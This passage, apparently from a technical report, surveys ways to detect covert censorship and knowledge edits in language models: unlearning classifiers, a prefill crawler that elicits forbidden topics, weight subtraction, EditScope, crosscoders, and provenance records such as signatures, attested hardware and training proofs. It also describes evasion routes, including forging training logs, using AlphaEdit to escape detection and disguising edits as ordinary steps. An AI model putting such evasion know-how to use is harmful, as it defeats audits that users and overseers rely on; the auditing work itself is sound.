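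NPO was much easier to detect than RMU. For Zephyr-7B, the classifier was right 99% to 100% of the time on every kind of question, probably because NPO damages a model's writing overall. RMU makes a narrower change, so its traces are clearer inside the model than in its text. When Chen and colleagues gave the classifier the model's internal activity from just before the final token scores, it was generally right more than 90% of the time on unrelated questions, even for Zephyr-7B.

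To locate the traces, they also recorded the activity in a layer over many answers, found the direction in which it varied most, and compared the two versions along that direction. With NPO, the activity had visibly shifted in the last layer. With RMU, the shift appeared instead in the earlier layers that the method had modified. The last layer still contained a trace, but only a more complex, non-linear analysis could separate the two versions there. In Yi-34B several layers had shifted, which may be why unlearning could be detected so often from its text.

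When trained only on questions about the forgotten subject, the classifier was 95% accurate for Llama on that subject but between 52% and 55% accurate on others. A classifier trained on one model could often recognise unlearning in another, but the one trained on Llama did this poorly.

The greatest obstacle for outsiders is getting examples to train the classifier on. Chen and colleagues had the original and unlearned versions of every model, but someone investigating a hosted chatbot usually has neither. The investigator could train the classifier on open-weight models and hope that it also works on the chatbot. Combining hundreds of answers would then help, since the figures in the table are for single answers, but it would not correct a classifier that misclassifies some other quirk of the chatbot as unlearning.

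The experiment also covered only broad, hazardous subjects and two unlearning methods. It did not test the removal of a single event or any form of knowledge editing. A positive result would not show censorship, because openly removing knowledge of biological weapons would leave the same kind of traces.

### Finding the topics a model refuses to discuss

If a covert edit takes the form of refusals, outsiders can search for the subject without knowing it in advance. Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, built a program called the Iterated Prefill Crawler to do this. It relies on *prefilling*, which means writing the beginning of the model's reply and letting the model continue. The crawler repeats three steps:

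1. It asks about a sensitive topic and begins the reply with words such as "I remember the full list of forbidden topics includes". The model continues with a list.
2. It removes topics that it has already found.
3. It tests each new topic by having the model write six requests about it and then answer them. If the model refuses at least half, the topic counts as forbidden and becomes a starting point for another round.

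Rager and colleagues first tried the crawler on Tulu-3-8B, whose developers have published its refusal training data. The data cover 36 topics, and the crawler found 31 of them with 1,000 prompts. (The paper's breakdown by category adds up to 30.) Asking the model to list its forbidden topics worked almost as well, finding about 77% with fewer prompts.

The crawler was more useful on DeepSeek-R1-70B, a version of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B that DeepSeek fine-tuned for reasoning. Asking the model directly revealed common restrictions, such as those on weapons and fraud, but missed the topics that are politically sensitive in China. The crawler found that the model refused to discuss Taiwan and Tibet, human rights, sensitive historical events and censorship. Llama-3.3-70B did not refuse these topics, so the refusals must have come from DeepSeek's fine-tuning.

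DeepSeek's model ended its reasoning as soon as it began in 96% of refusals. It also did this before some short, harmless answers and before longer ones that repeated the Chinese government's position. Missing reasoning may therefore help investigators find scripted answers that they would overlook if they only counted refusals, although it is not proof by itself.

The crawler also found refusals in R1-1776, which the AI company Perplexity had made by fine-tuning DeepSeek's model to remove its censorship. The full-precision version answered questions about the 1989 Tiananmen protests and the other sensitive topics, but the quantized version refused ten groups of these topics. Perplexity's own service behaved similarly. An engineer at the company confirmed that the service was running the quantized version, while Perplexity had tested the full-precision one during development. The company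 fixed the problem by 8 April 2025.

This episode shows the risk of inferring motive from a pattern of refusals. Perplexity had tried to remove the model's political censorship, and the quantization accidentally brought it back. A customer who compared the company's published test results with its service would have found undisclosed censorship on exactly the topics that China's government restricts.

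Rager and colleagues acknowledge that the crawler cannot show whether refusals are deliberate. It also needs prefilling, which OpenAI, Google and xAI did not offer at the time. Because the third step looks for refusals, the crawler would miss a model that readily described the 1974 strike but left out the shooting.

### Comparing languages, versions and rival models

To find an altered answer that is not a refusal, investigators need something to compare it with. Each comparison rules out different explanations.

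| Comparison | What a difference suggests | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The same model in two languages | The model knows the fact in at least one language | Training text that differs between the languages |
| Earlier and later versions | Something changed between the two dates | Retraining, quantization or new style instructions |
| Models from rival developers | A model of this kind could have known the fact | Different training data or a smaller model |

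Comparing two versions of a model is usually the most informative method, especially if the comparison includes similar events. Suppose an investigator asks each version about the miners' strike 20 times. The earlier version mentions the shooting in 18 answers and the later version in one, a fall of 85 percentage points. Mentions of deaths in other strikes of the 1970s fall from 15 to 14, or by 5 points. The 80-point difference is hard to attribute to a general change such as shorter answers. If the later version still mentions the shooting in another language, the fact is probably still in the weights.

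Log-probabilities allow a more precise comparison. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) measures how far unlearning has affected each statement $x$ by subtracting the original model's loss from the new model's:

$$\text{drift}(x) = L_{\text{new}}(x) - L_{\text{old}}(x)$$

If the log-probability of a sentence about the shooting falls from −20 to −45, its drift is 25. A drift close to zero for similar sentences about other strikes would suggest that the change was selective. But the investigator needs both versions of the model and a way to get the probability of a sentence they choose. Hosted services that return log-probabilities typically do so only for the most likely tokens in the model's reply.

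Comparing versions of a model can sometimes recover the missing material. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* describes an attack that extracts removed data from a model whose developer retrained it without that data. The attacker needs access to the token scores from before and after the removal. The attack harms people whose personal data the developer deleted, but a historian could use the same kind of comparison to investigate censorship.

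Identifying which subject was changed is much harder without an earlier version of the model or access to its weights. In *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025) picked out forgotten examples with up to 99% accuracy, using a method that requires the weights. Mou reports that attempts without the weights barely did better than guessing.

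### Why omissions are harder to find than refusals

Most refusals have a recognisable form, so a program can find them without any information about the subject. The user's question also identifies the subject being refused. An omission has no particular wording, so a reader can notice it only by knowing that the missing fact exists and belongs in the answer. To measure how much censored Chinese models left out, researchers first had to collect more than 1,500 facts from another model.

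Answers vary by chance, which makes changes harder to detect, especially for facts the model rarely mentioned to begin with. If a model normally mentions a particular shooting in 60% of its answers, it will omit it from five answers in a row about 1% of the time, so five answers without it are reasonable evidence of a change. If the model used to mention it in only 20% of answers, it would take 21 answers in a row without it to provide equally strong evidence.

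Searching widely also creates false leads. Suppose an investigator with no particular suspicion checks 10,000 historical events, using enough answers to keep the false-alarm rate at 1%. If the operator has altered one event, the search will produce about 100 false alarms and find at most one real change. Repeating the test on the flagged events will eliminate most of the false alarms. Some will remain because the model has changed for innocent reasons, and somebody has to examine each of those by hand.

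Knowledge editing can make the search even harder. If an edit changes the model's answer to describe a peaceful end to the strike, a program that checks whether the answer covers the end of the strike will find nothing missing. The investigator has to compare the answer's details with a reliable independent account.

### Archives of dated answers

Comparing versions of a hosted model depends on someone having saved the old version's answers. The border-input test also needs reference answers from before the change.

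A useful archive would contain the full text of many answers to each question, with the date, the exact wording of the question, the model version and the temperature. Scores or summaries would not be enough, because they might leave out the detail that later disappeared from the model's answers. Repeated answers are needed to distinguish a change from ordinary variation. The archive should also cover similar events and several languages, so that investigators can check whether a change was selective.

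Nobody knows in advance which facts an operator will target, but open-ended questions would partly solve this problem. If the archive asked for the main labour disputes of the 1970s, or for cases in which soldiers killed civilians, some of the saved answers might mention the miners even though nobody had thought to ask about them. An investigator could then look for events that appear in the old answers but not in the new ones.

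Chauvin and colleagues report that DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. An archive does not need to be updated as often. Asking 10,000 questions 20 times each, with 300-token answers, would produce 60 million tokens. At the GPT-4.1 price of $12 per million, that would cost $720, plus a small charge for the questions. Doing this monthly would cost less than $9,000 a year for each model, and archivists could use the cheap tests for change to decide when to collect an extra set.

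## Detecting edits with access to the weights

Anyone can look for changes in the weights of an open-weight model, and an auditor can do the same for a hosted model if the operator gives them access. The methods differ in what they require and what they can detect.

| Method | What the investigator needs | What it can reveal | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the original weights | Both versions of the model | The edited layer, the subject and the new answer | Follows from the editing formula |
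| Classifying facts | The altered model, a list of facts to check and the name of the editing method | Which facts on the list someone edited | Laboratory edits |
| Tracing an edit | The altered weights and hundreds of practice edits | The new answer, but not the subject | Laboratory edits |
| Reversing an edit | The altered weights | Roughly what the model answered before | Laboratory edits |
| Measuring gradients | The altered weights and a list of questions | Which question the model unlearned | Laboratory unlearning, partly of facts about real people |
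| Comparing features | Two models, which can come from different developers | Broad tendencies that only one of them has | Released models, including two Chinese ones that censor |

### Subtracting the original

An investigator who has both versions of a model can subtract one set of weights from the other. If the only change was an edit with ROME, the result is zero everywhere except in one matrix. In the small example used earlier to explain ROME, the edit that moved the Space Needle to Paris leaves

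$$W_{\text{new}} - W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both rows of the difference are multiples of $(1, 0)$, so its rank is one. The row $(1, 0)$ is the Space Needle's key, and the column $(-1, 1)$ is the change from the old value to the new one. The difference therefore shows both which subject was edited and the direction in which its answer moved.

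In a real model, the row is the key multiplied by $C^{-1}$. The investigator can estimate $C$ from ordinary text, multiply the row by it to recover the key's direction, and run names through the model until one produces a matching key. The investigator then only needs to ask both versions of the model about that subject. A batch of 20 edits with MEMIT leaves a difference of rank at most 20 in each edited layer, so no single row identifies a subject, but the investigator can still check whether a suspected subject fits the 20 directions.

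Ordinary fine-tuning blurs this picture because it changes nearly every weight a little. Suppose that the developer also fine-tuned the small model, which added 0.1 and −0.2 to the top row and 0.05 and 0.1 to the bottom row. The difference becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} -0.9 & -0.2 \\ 1.05 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

which has rank two. A *singular value decomposition* splits any matrix into rank-one pieces and orders them by size. Here the larger piece has size 1.40 and the smaller one 0.09. The row direction of the larger piece is about $(0.99, 0.15)$, still close to the Space Needle's key, because the edit was much bigger than the other changes. If the fine-tuning had moved the weights as far as the edit did, the largest piece might have pointed somewhere else entirely. A new release often follows a good deal of further training, which could bury a few edits. Low rank is not proof of a knowledge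 edit either, since LoRA fine-tuning also leaves a low-rank difference.

Most unlearning methods are short runs of fine-tuning, so they leave no such simple pattern. But comparing the model before and after unlearning can still expose what it lost. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* (2024) describes one attack that queries both versions to infer whether a given text was unlearned, and another that uses the weights to reconstruct the unlearned text.

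### Checking facts one at a time

If a developer edits a model before releasing it, outsiders have no original weights to subtract from the released ones. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), by the same group as *Position*, proposes a test for this situation. The group attempted 1,000 edits with each of four methods on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights. The methods were ROME, MEMIT, MEND and MALMEN, which is a trained editor like MEND but handles many edits at once.

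For each fact, they gave the model a reworded question and recorded the activity in its last layer and its 1,000 highest probabilities for the next token. They then trained a classifier on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table shows its F1 score on deliberately false facts. F1 combines the share of edited facts that the classifier finds with the share of facts it flags that were actually edited, and guessing scores about 50%.

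| Editing method | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 92.7% | 90.7% |
| MEMIT | 74.5% | 77.9% |
| MALMEN | 67.7% | 62.0% |
| MEND | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| None (a check on the test itself) | 49.6% | 46.2% |

ROME edits are easy to detect because they make the model overconfident in the new answer. MEND also raises the probabilities of answers it did not edit, so edited facts stand out less. The classifier did better on MEND when it used only the probabilities, scoring 73.0% and 76.5%. In most cases, the ten highest probabilities worked almost as well as the top 1,000, so the test might be possible on hosted services that return log-probabilities.

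An investigator could train such a classifier on their own edits, without needing any confirmed ones. When the researchers trained it on their edits to the original GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, it detected ROME edits about as well in versions that other people had fine-tuned to follow instructions as in the originals. It was much less reliable when the type of fact changed. After training on one collection of MALMEN edits, it scored 26% on another collection in GPT-J and 7% in GPT-2 XL. The researchers always knew which editing method they were looking for, and did not test whether a classifier trained on one method recognises edits made with another.

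The test was also harder when edited and unedited facts had the same answer. For MEMIT edits to GPT-J, the score on one collection fell from 88.7% to 71.3%. This would matter in the miners' case, because many other strikes really did end peacefully.

The biggest practical problem is that someone has to supply the facts to check. Even for ROME edits to GPT-J, the classifier wrongly flagged about 8.7% of unedited facts. At that rate, a search of 10,000 historical events would produce roughly 870 false alarms.

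### Reading the new answer out of the weights

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, removed the need for a list of facts. Their method, EditScope, uses the edited matrix itself as the input:

1. The investigator makes 600 practice edits with known new answers and saves the edited matrix from each.
2. The software inserts these matrices into the model one at a time. The text input is always the same five meaningless tokens.
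3. It trains other weights in the model until the model responds to each matrix with the new answer from that edit.
4. The investigator inserts the suspect matrix and reads the response.

For the Space Needle, the response should be "Paris". The table shows how often EditScope found the correct new answer for kinds of fact that appeared in the practice edits, such as a person's citizenship, and for kinds that did not.

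| Editing method | Model | Familiar kinds of fact | New kinds of fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| ROME | Llama-3-8B | 96.5% | 91.2% |
| ROME | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 87.5% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
| MEMIT | Mistral-7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama-3-8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

EditScope works well when the new answer dominates the edited matrix, as it does after ROME. AlphaEdit inserts facts with less overconfidence, and EditScope almost never recovers them. An operator who wanted to avoid detection could use AlphaEdit, which is public and also damages the model less.

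Youssef and colleagues could make their practice edits on an unaltered model, but an investigator who has only the suspect model would have to make them on top of the existing edit, which may work less well.

EditScope reveals the new answer, "Paris", but not the subject, "Space Needle". To narrow the search for the subject, Youssef and colleagues trained a second classifier to predict the kind of fact from the edited matrix. It chose correctly among 30 kinds 65% of the time for GPT-2 XL but only 27% for Llama-3-8B. Guessing would be right about 4% of the time. The investigator would still have to look for subjects that the model wrongly connects with Paris. If the operator had replaced an account of a shooting with "I don't know", the recovered answer would fit any subject.

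### Undoing an edit

Youssef and colleagues also found a way to undo an edit without knowing what it changed. They split the edited matrix with a singular value decomposition and deleted the largest pieces, expecting the edit to be concentrated there. In GPT-2 XL the largest piece pointed in almost the same direction as the ROME edit, with a similarity of 0.98 out of 1. In Llama-3-8B the similarity was only 0.20, because the edit was spread over several pieces.

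A reversal was counted as successful if the model's next token was again the one the original model would have produced. With the best number of deleted pieces, this succeeded for 94% of ROME edits to GPT-2 XL, 80% of those to GPT-J and Llama-3-8B, and 63% of those to Qwen2.5-7B. Deleting 15 pieces did not measurably harm Llama-3-8B's performance on six general tests. AlphaEdit was again harder to counter, and reversing 64% of its edits to Llama-3-8B took 2,162 deletions.

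Reversing an edit does not reliably restore the model's original answer. Llama-3-8B originally gave "Canada" when completing a sentence about the citizenship of the singer Doug Paisley. An edit changed this to "Belgium", and the reversal produced "the United States". Some edits to Qwen2.5-7B survived the reversal, and the model still gave Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. If deleting a few pieces made a model output the claim that soldiers had shot striking miners, the investigator would have a good lead, but would need to confirm the shooting from other sources.

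The same technique can suggest that a matrix has been edited even if the investigator doesn't know the subject of the edit. Youssef and colleagues deleted between 0 and 15 pieces and had the models continue 100 unrelated passages from Wikipedia. An unedited GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage, and an edited one produced 2.46. The gap was much smaller for Llama-3-8B, which averaged 1.36 unedited and 1.84 edited.

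Another sign of a ROME edit, increased similarity between the rows of the edited matrix, appears in GPT-2 XL but not noticeably in the newer Llama-3-8B. In GPT-2 XL, the edit pushes most rows in the same direction, and for one kind of fact this made the rows more than 175 times as similar to each other as before. In Llama-3-8B, the edit pushes about half of the rows one way and half the other, and their similarity does not noticeably change.

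### Finding what a model unlearned

Unlearning can leave a mark in the weights around the question it targeted, even though it may leave no new answer to trace. *FUMA* (by Mou, Deepak and colleagues) describes how to find this mark. The paper is a Stanford version of the study by Deepak and colleagues.

One experiment used gradient difference to make Llama-2-7B forget one question and its answer at a time. The changes went into *adapters*, the small extra matrices that LoRA trains while the original weights stay frozen. The investigator then received the unlearned model and five questions, and had to pick the question the model had unlearned.

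| Evidence | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 20% |
| GPT-4's judgement of the model's answers | 23% |
| The model's loss on each question | 20% |
| The change in loss since the original model | 49% |
| The size of the gradient | 41% |
| The gradient in the adapters, divided by the gradient in the other weights | 99% |

Unlearning sharply raises the loss for one question and barely changes it for similar ones. Mou and colleagues think this creates a steep bump in the loss, so the gradient is unusually large at the forgotten question even if the loss isn't. The gradient is especially large in the adapters, because all the unlearning happened there.

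The last method also picked the right question from 1,000 candidates 98% of the time. In another test, the researchers searched 2,878 questions about 200 public figures, including Stephen King. They ranked the people first, then the questions about the top three, and found the unlearned question in 27 of 30 models. This test is closer to political censorship than tests on invented authors, because Llama-2-7B had learned these facts in pre-training.

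However, the 99% figure depends on being able to tell the adapters from the other weights. If a developer merges the adapters into the main weights before releasing a model, an outsider can't calculate the ratio. They could still measure the size of the gradient, but that picked the right question only 41% of the time. Mou and colleagues expect their method to extend to unlearning that changes all the weights, since the size of the adapters made little difference, but they have not tested this. The method also works only if the model has unlearned one of the questions on the list. It ranks the questions, so one comes first even if nobody has altered the model.

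More thorough unlearning was easier to detect. When the model had unlearned 20 questions on the same subject instead of one, the correct question stood out from the others far more clearly. An operator who tried to remove every detail of the miners' shooting might therefore leave a stronger trace than one who removed a single sentence.

### Comparing two models feature by feature

*Model diffing* compares the internal activity of two models to find general differences between them, without requiring a list of suspected facts. Models seem to represent many ideas as directions in their activity. A program called a *crosscoder* learns a dictionary of these directions, or *features*, for both models at once.

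Researchers run the same text through models A and B and record the activity of one layer in each, $a^A$ and $a^B$. They train the crosscoder to rebuild both from a single list of feature strengths $f_i$:

$$a^A \approx \sum_i f_i \, d_i^A, \qquad a^B \approx \sum_i f_i \, d_i^B$$

Feature $i$ has direction $d_i^A$ in model A and $d_i^B$ in model B. Only a few features can be active at a time, which makes each one more likely to represent something recognisable. If $d_i^B$ is zero, the feature isn't used to reconstruct model B's activations, so it is exclusive to model A.

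An ordinary crosscoder rarely finds features exclusive to one model, because a shared feature reduces the error for both. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) therefore reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model and left 90% for shared features. They used 131,072 features and trained on 100 million pairs of activity lists from web pages and chats. Recording the activity took three Nvidia H100 chips about a day, and training took one chip another day. A university or a newspaper with technical help could afford this.

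Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 then described each feature based on the texts that activated it most, and flagged features that might involve censorship, deception or other problems. The researchers tested flagged features by *steering*, which means adding a feature's direction to a model's activity, or subtracting it, while the model writes. They compared Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b with a small DeepSeek model.

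| Model | Exclusive feature | Effect of adding it | Effect of subtracting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Alignment with the Chinese Communist Party | Propaganda about Tiananmen Square | A more truthful answer in place of a refusal |
| Llama-3.1-8B | American exceptionalism | Strong claims that the United States is superior | Nothing interpretable |
| gpt-oss-20b | Refusal on copyright grounds | A refusal to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich | Attempts to reproduce protected text, mostly invented |

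Qwen3-8B also had narrower features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and accusations that China traps poor countries in debt. The DeepSeek model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had its own feature for alignment with the party, but it is built on Qwen3-8B, so this is not independent confirmation.

To check the main political features, Jiralerspong and Bricken steered both models with them on 30 questions and had Claude rate the answers. Each feature strongly affected its own model and hardly affected the other. They also trained a separate conversion between the two models' activity and used it to transfer each feature to the other model, where it did not have the same effect. Finally, they retrained the crosscoder with different settings and random starting points. The party-alignment feature appeared in all five runs, American exceptionalism in four, and the narrower Chinese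 features in two or three.

Most of the features that the crosscoder marked as exclusive did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. For example, one feature in Qwen3-8B responded to text about Falun Gong, but steering with it had no consistent effect. In a simulation with known differences, reserving part of the dictionary recovered more of the real differences but generally also produced more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken recommend using the method for screening, then testing each promising feature separately. An exclusive feature means only that the other model has no matching direction for the idea, and that model may still have learned the idea.

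Crosscoders are the only method in this section that researchers have tried on political censorship in released models, and they worked. The researchers had expected to find the political features because of earlier research on forbidden topics, so the copyright feature is better evidence that crosscoders can reveal something nobody was looking for.

A crosscoder may well miss a covert edit to one event. The features it found in Qwen3-8B cover large political themes, and a dictionary built from general text might never include a feature for one miners' strike. In preliminary experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken had trouble isolating features when they compared a base model with its fine-tuned version, which seems the obvious kind of comparison to make when looking for an edit. Other researchers have had some success with such pairs.

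### Who made the change, and why

The weights contain no record of who changed them, when or why. The difference matrix for the Space Needle would be the same whether an engineer was testing the software, correcting what looked like an error or obeying a government. Developers also use knowledge editing for routine updates, so an edit is not suspicious in itself. Similarly, Jiralerspong and Bricken do not claim to know whether the features in Qwen3-8B came from deliberate training or from the text that the model learned from. Censored newspapers in that text could plausibly have produced them.

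Comparing copies of a model can narrow down who made an edit. If the edit is already in the developer's official download, someone made it before the release. If it appears only in a copy uploaded by a third party, suspicion falls on the uploader. Neither result shows whether an employee acted alone or followed instructions.

Evidence of motive would probably have to come from a pattern of edits, as it did when Tiffert showed which scholars and phrases the Chinese databases had removed. One false statement about a strike could be a failed correction, but 40 edits that all protect the same general would be hard to explain innocently. EditScope would recover only the 40 new answers. To learn whom the edits protect, an investigator would also need their subjects, which are much easier to recover from the original weights.

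## Records that would prove what was changed

A model's weights don't show how it was trained or later changed. If a model has no account of the miners' shooting, its operator can say that the training data never included one. Checking that claim requires someone to keep records while training, changing and running the model.

### Why weights do not prove how they were made

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the same weights can result from training with or without a given item. The argument goes as follows:

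1. Training proceeds in small steps. At each step, the software averages the gradients of a *batch* of examples and moves the weights according to that average.
2. Different batches can have the same average. If an article about the shooting has a gradient of 5 for some weight and another article has −1, the average is 2. Two unrelated articles with gradients of 1 and 3 would move the weight just as far.
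3. A developer that has logged its training can therefore *forge* the log. Wherever a batch contains the unwanted article, the developer substitutes a batch without it that produces nearly the same step.
4. A verifier checks a log by recomputing each step and comparing the result with the recorded weights. Small differences are normal because computers round numbers, so the verifier has to tolerate some error. If the forged steps stay within that tolerance, the log passes.

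The developer now has a valid log of training without the article, although the developer has not changed any weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that neither the final weights nor the sequence of weights during training can prove a deletion. An auditor has to check the process that produced the weights.

Large batches make forging easier because their averages are more alike. If single examples have gradients with total variance $\sigma^2$, the average $\bar{g}$ of a random batch of $b$ examples satisfies

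$$P\left(\lVert \bar{g} - \mu \rVert \ge \varepsilon\right) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{b\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the average over all possible examples. With $\sigma^2 = 1$ and batches of 1,000, at least 90% of batches lie within 0.1 of $\mu$, and so within 0.2 of one another. In an experiment with a small network that reads handwritten digits, Thudi and colleagues tried random substitute batches of 1,000 images and kept the closest. The weights after a forged step were only about 0.000001 away from the recorded ones, measured as the straight-line distance between the two sets.

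In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured ordinary rounding noise in several kinds of network and found that the errors from existing forgeries were often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who sets the tolerance at the level of the noise would catch those forgeries. Better forgeries may exist, but *The Measure of Deception* (2025) calculates that the chance of finding a suitable substitute at random is extremely small unless someone engineers the data. Forging is therefore a weaker practical threat than it first appeared.

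Thudi and colleagues point out that making the log unchangeable would not be enough, because the developer could create a new log containing the substitute batches. Even proof that the developer used those batches would not show where the data came from or why the developer chose them.

### One edit, made before or after signing

Suppose a developer trains a model that can describe the shooting, and an engineer then uses ROME to make it say that the strike ended peacefully. The engineer might edit the model before the developer signs and releases it, or might edit the copy behind the company's chatbot after the developer has signed and released the original. The timing largely determines which records would expose the edit.

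| Record | Edit made before signing | Edit made after signing |
|---|---|---|
| Hash and signature | Not exposed | Exposed to anyone who has the edited file |
| Public log of versions | Not exposed | Shows that a new version exists, if the operator logs it |
| Attested hardware | Not exposed | Exposed to users whose software checks the hash |
| Proof of the whole training run | Exposed, unless the operator disguises the edit as training | Exposed, because the new weights have no proof |
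| Published prompts and change logs | Not exposed | Exposed only if the operator reports it |
| Edit declaration | Exposed only if the operator reports it | Exposed only if the operator reports it |

### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash* turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing one weight in a model file produces a completely different string, and a good hash function makes it impractical to find two files with the same string. The developer signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If the scheme is sound and the private key stays secret, a valid signature proves that the developer signed that exact file.

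If an engineer edits the downloadable model after it is signed, its hash no longer matches the signed one. If the developer has published a separate hash for each matrix, investigators can see that only one matrix in one layer has changed, as they would expect after a ROME edit. But innocent changes also alter the hashes. Quantizing a model changes them throughout, and nobody can tell from them whether the copy has lost any knowledge of history.

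If the engineer makes the edit before the developer signs the model, the signature covers the false account of the strike too. Every later signature check succeeds, and users may trust the model more because it is signed. A signature proves that a file hasn't changed since it was signed, but it isn't evidence that the developer was honest about what went into it.

### Public logs of released versions

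An *append-only log* is a public list to which an operator can add entries but from which it cannot quietly remove any. Each entry contains the hash of a released version and is chained to the entry before it:

$$h_n = H(h_{n-1}, x_n)$$

Here $x_n$ is the new entry and $H$ is the hash function. Altering an old entry would change every later value of $h$, so anyone who had saved a recent value would notice.

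Such a log stops an operator from denying that it released a version or from changing the release date afterwards. For a hosted model, the operator could also deposit a sealed copy of each version with a library and log its hash. Years later, an auditor could open the copy and use the hash to confirm that nobody had altered it. The copy would preserve the earlier version for comparison, as the paper journals did when they exposed the missing Chinese law articles.

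Readers can't tell from the log what changed. If the engineer edits the chatbot and the company logs the result as a routine update, the new hash looks like any other. If the company doesn't log the edit, the log helps users only if they can find out which version of the chatbot they are talking to.

### Attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The chip can also issue an *attestation*, which *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes as a way for a remote party to verify that a specific program, identified by something like a hash, is running in a genuine protected area. *Attestable Audits* (2025) applies this to language models. A user sends a prompt to a protected model and receives the answer with an attestation of the model that produced it. The user's software could then compare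 the attested hash with the one in the public log.

This used to be difficult for models that need several graphics chips, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a server that protects all of them together. The server encrypts the connections between the chips, and the chips release their encryption keys only after the attestation checks succeed. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that encrypting the connection between processor and graphics chip slows a Llama model with 8 billion weights by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

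Attested hardware is the best protection against an edit made to a hosted model after signing, because the hash of the model's weights would no longer match the reference hash. It does not protect against an earlier edit. *EnclaveX* (2026) explains that a verifier compares a graphics chip's measurements with reference values and assumes that the chip is in the expected state if they match. Similarly, if the reference hash was computed from the weights of an edited model, a match confirms only that the user is getting the edited model.

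The attestation also has to cover the system prompt, the retrieved documents and any output filter, since the company could use any of these to hide the shooting without changing the weights. Users must also trust the chip's manufacturer. Cai and colleagues describe attested hardware as a possible way to prove which model a host runs, but it requires providers to cooperate by adopting it. The statistical tests of a host's answers need less cooperation but give less certainty.

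### Proofs of training and fine-tuning

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a company prove that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the private data. The company first publishes *commitments* to its weights and data, which prevent it from changing them later without disclosing what they are. It then proves that each training step follows from the committed weights and data. The proof is quick to check but slow to produce. In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) say that proving the full training of a large language model takes too much computation to be practical. They cite an earlier system, Kaizen, that needed almost 15 minutes per step for an image network with only 10 million weights.

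Proving LoRA fine-tuning takes less computation because only a few small matrices change. Liao, Wang and colleagues did this in *zkLoRA* (2025) for models with up to 13 billion weights. For the slowest model, preparing the commitments and the proof took about 13 minutes per step of one training example, so a thousand steps would take about nine days on one chip. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step of 2,048 tokens, and a laptop could check the final proof in under a fifth of a second.

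Other systems repeat some or all of the computation instead of proving it mathematically. In *Verde* (2025), several servers run the same training program, and a referee settles any disagreement between them. The servers need software that gives bit-for-bit identical results on different chips. Such software would also help against forged logs, since a verifier who expects no rounding noise can reject any error. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system that recomputes selected parts of a fine-tuning run inside protected hardware and tells the client only whether they were correct.

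*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that keeps a signed, append-only record of a training run. At every step, the software records a hash of the data and compact fingerprints of the weights before and after. It also replays randomly selected steps to check them. The design assumes that the trainer cannot tamper with the program that signs the record.

| System | What it checks | Largest model tested | Cost |
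|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | Every step of full training | 10.1 million weights | 882 seconds of proving per step |
| Liao and colleagues | Every step of LoRA fine-tuning | 13 billion | About 13 minutes per one-example step |
| *Verde* | Training repeated on several servers | 1 billion | About 60% overhead on each server, and at least two servers |
| Liu and Sharma | Random steps of full training | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time |

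Random checks are more likely to catch sustained cheating than a single edit. Suppose the software replays a random 1% of training steps and the engineer disguises the ROME edit as one ordinary step. The replay would miss the edit 99% of the time. If the engineer instead needed 300 false steps, the chance of missing them all would be about 5%.

A proof of every step from the random starting weights to the release would expose the ROME edit, because no valid training step produces it. A proof of only the fine-tuning would miss an edit made before the fine-tuning began. If the engineer instead trained the model on false accounts of the strike, the proof would confirm only that the developer trained on the committed data, which outsiders cannot read. Liu and Sharma's record would let a verifier check whether the training data included a particular text, such as a newspaper report from 1974.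 If the report was missing, the developer might have removed it or never had it.

### Proving what a finished model would say

Liang and colleagues test the finished model to avoid the computation needed to prove how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the test sentences, so the developer cannot adjust the model to pass. The developer then returns the model's loss on those sentences, with a proof that the committed weights produced it.

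This suits an investigation of a hosted model. The auditor could obtain the exact loss of any sentence about the shooting, which most hosted services do not offer. If the company had also committed to the previous version, the auditor could calculate how much the sentence's loss rose between the two versions (its drift) without seeing either set of weights. Sentences about other strikes would again be the comparison.

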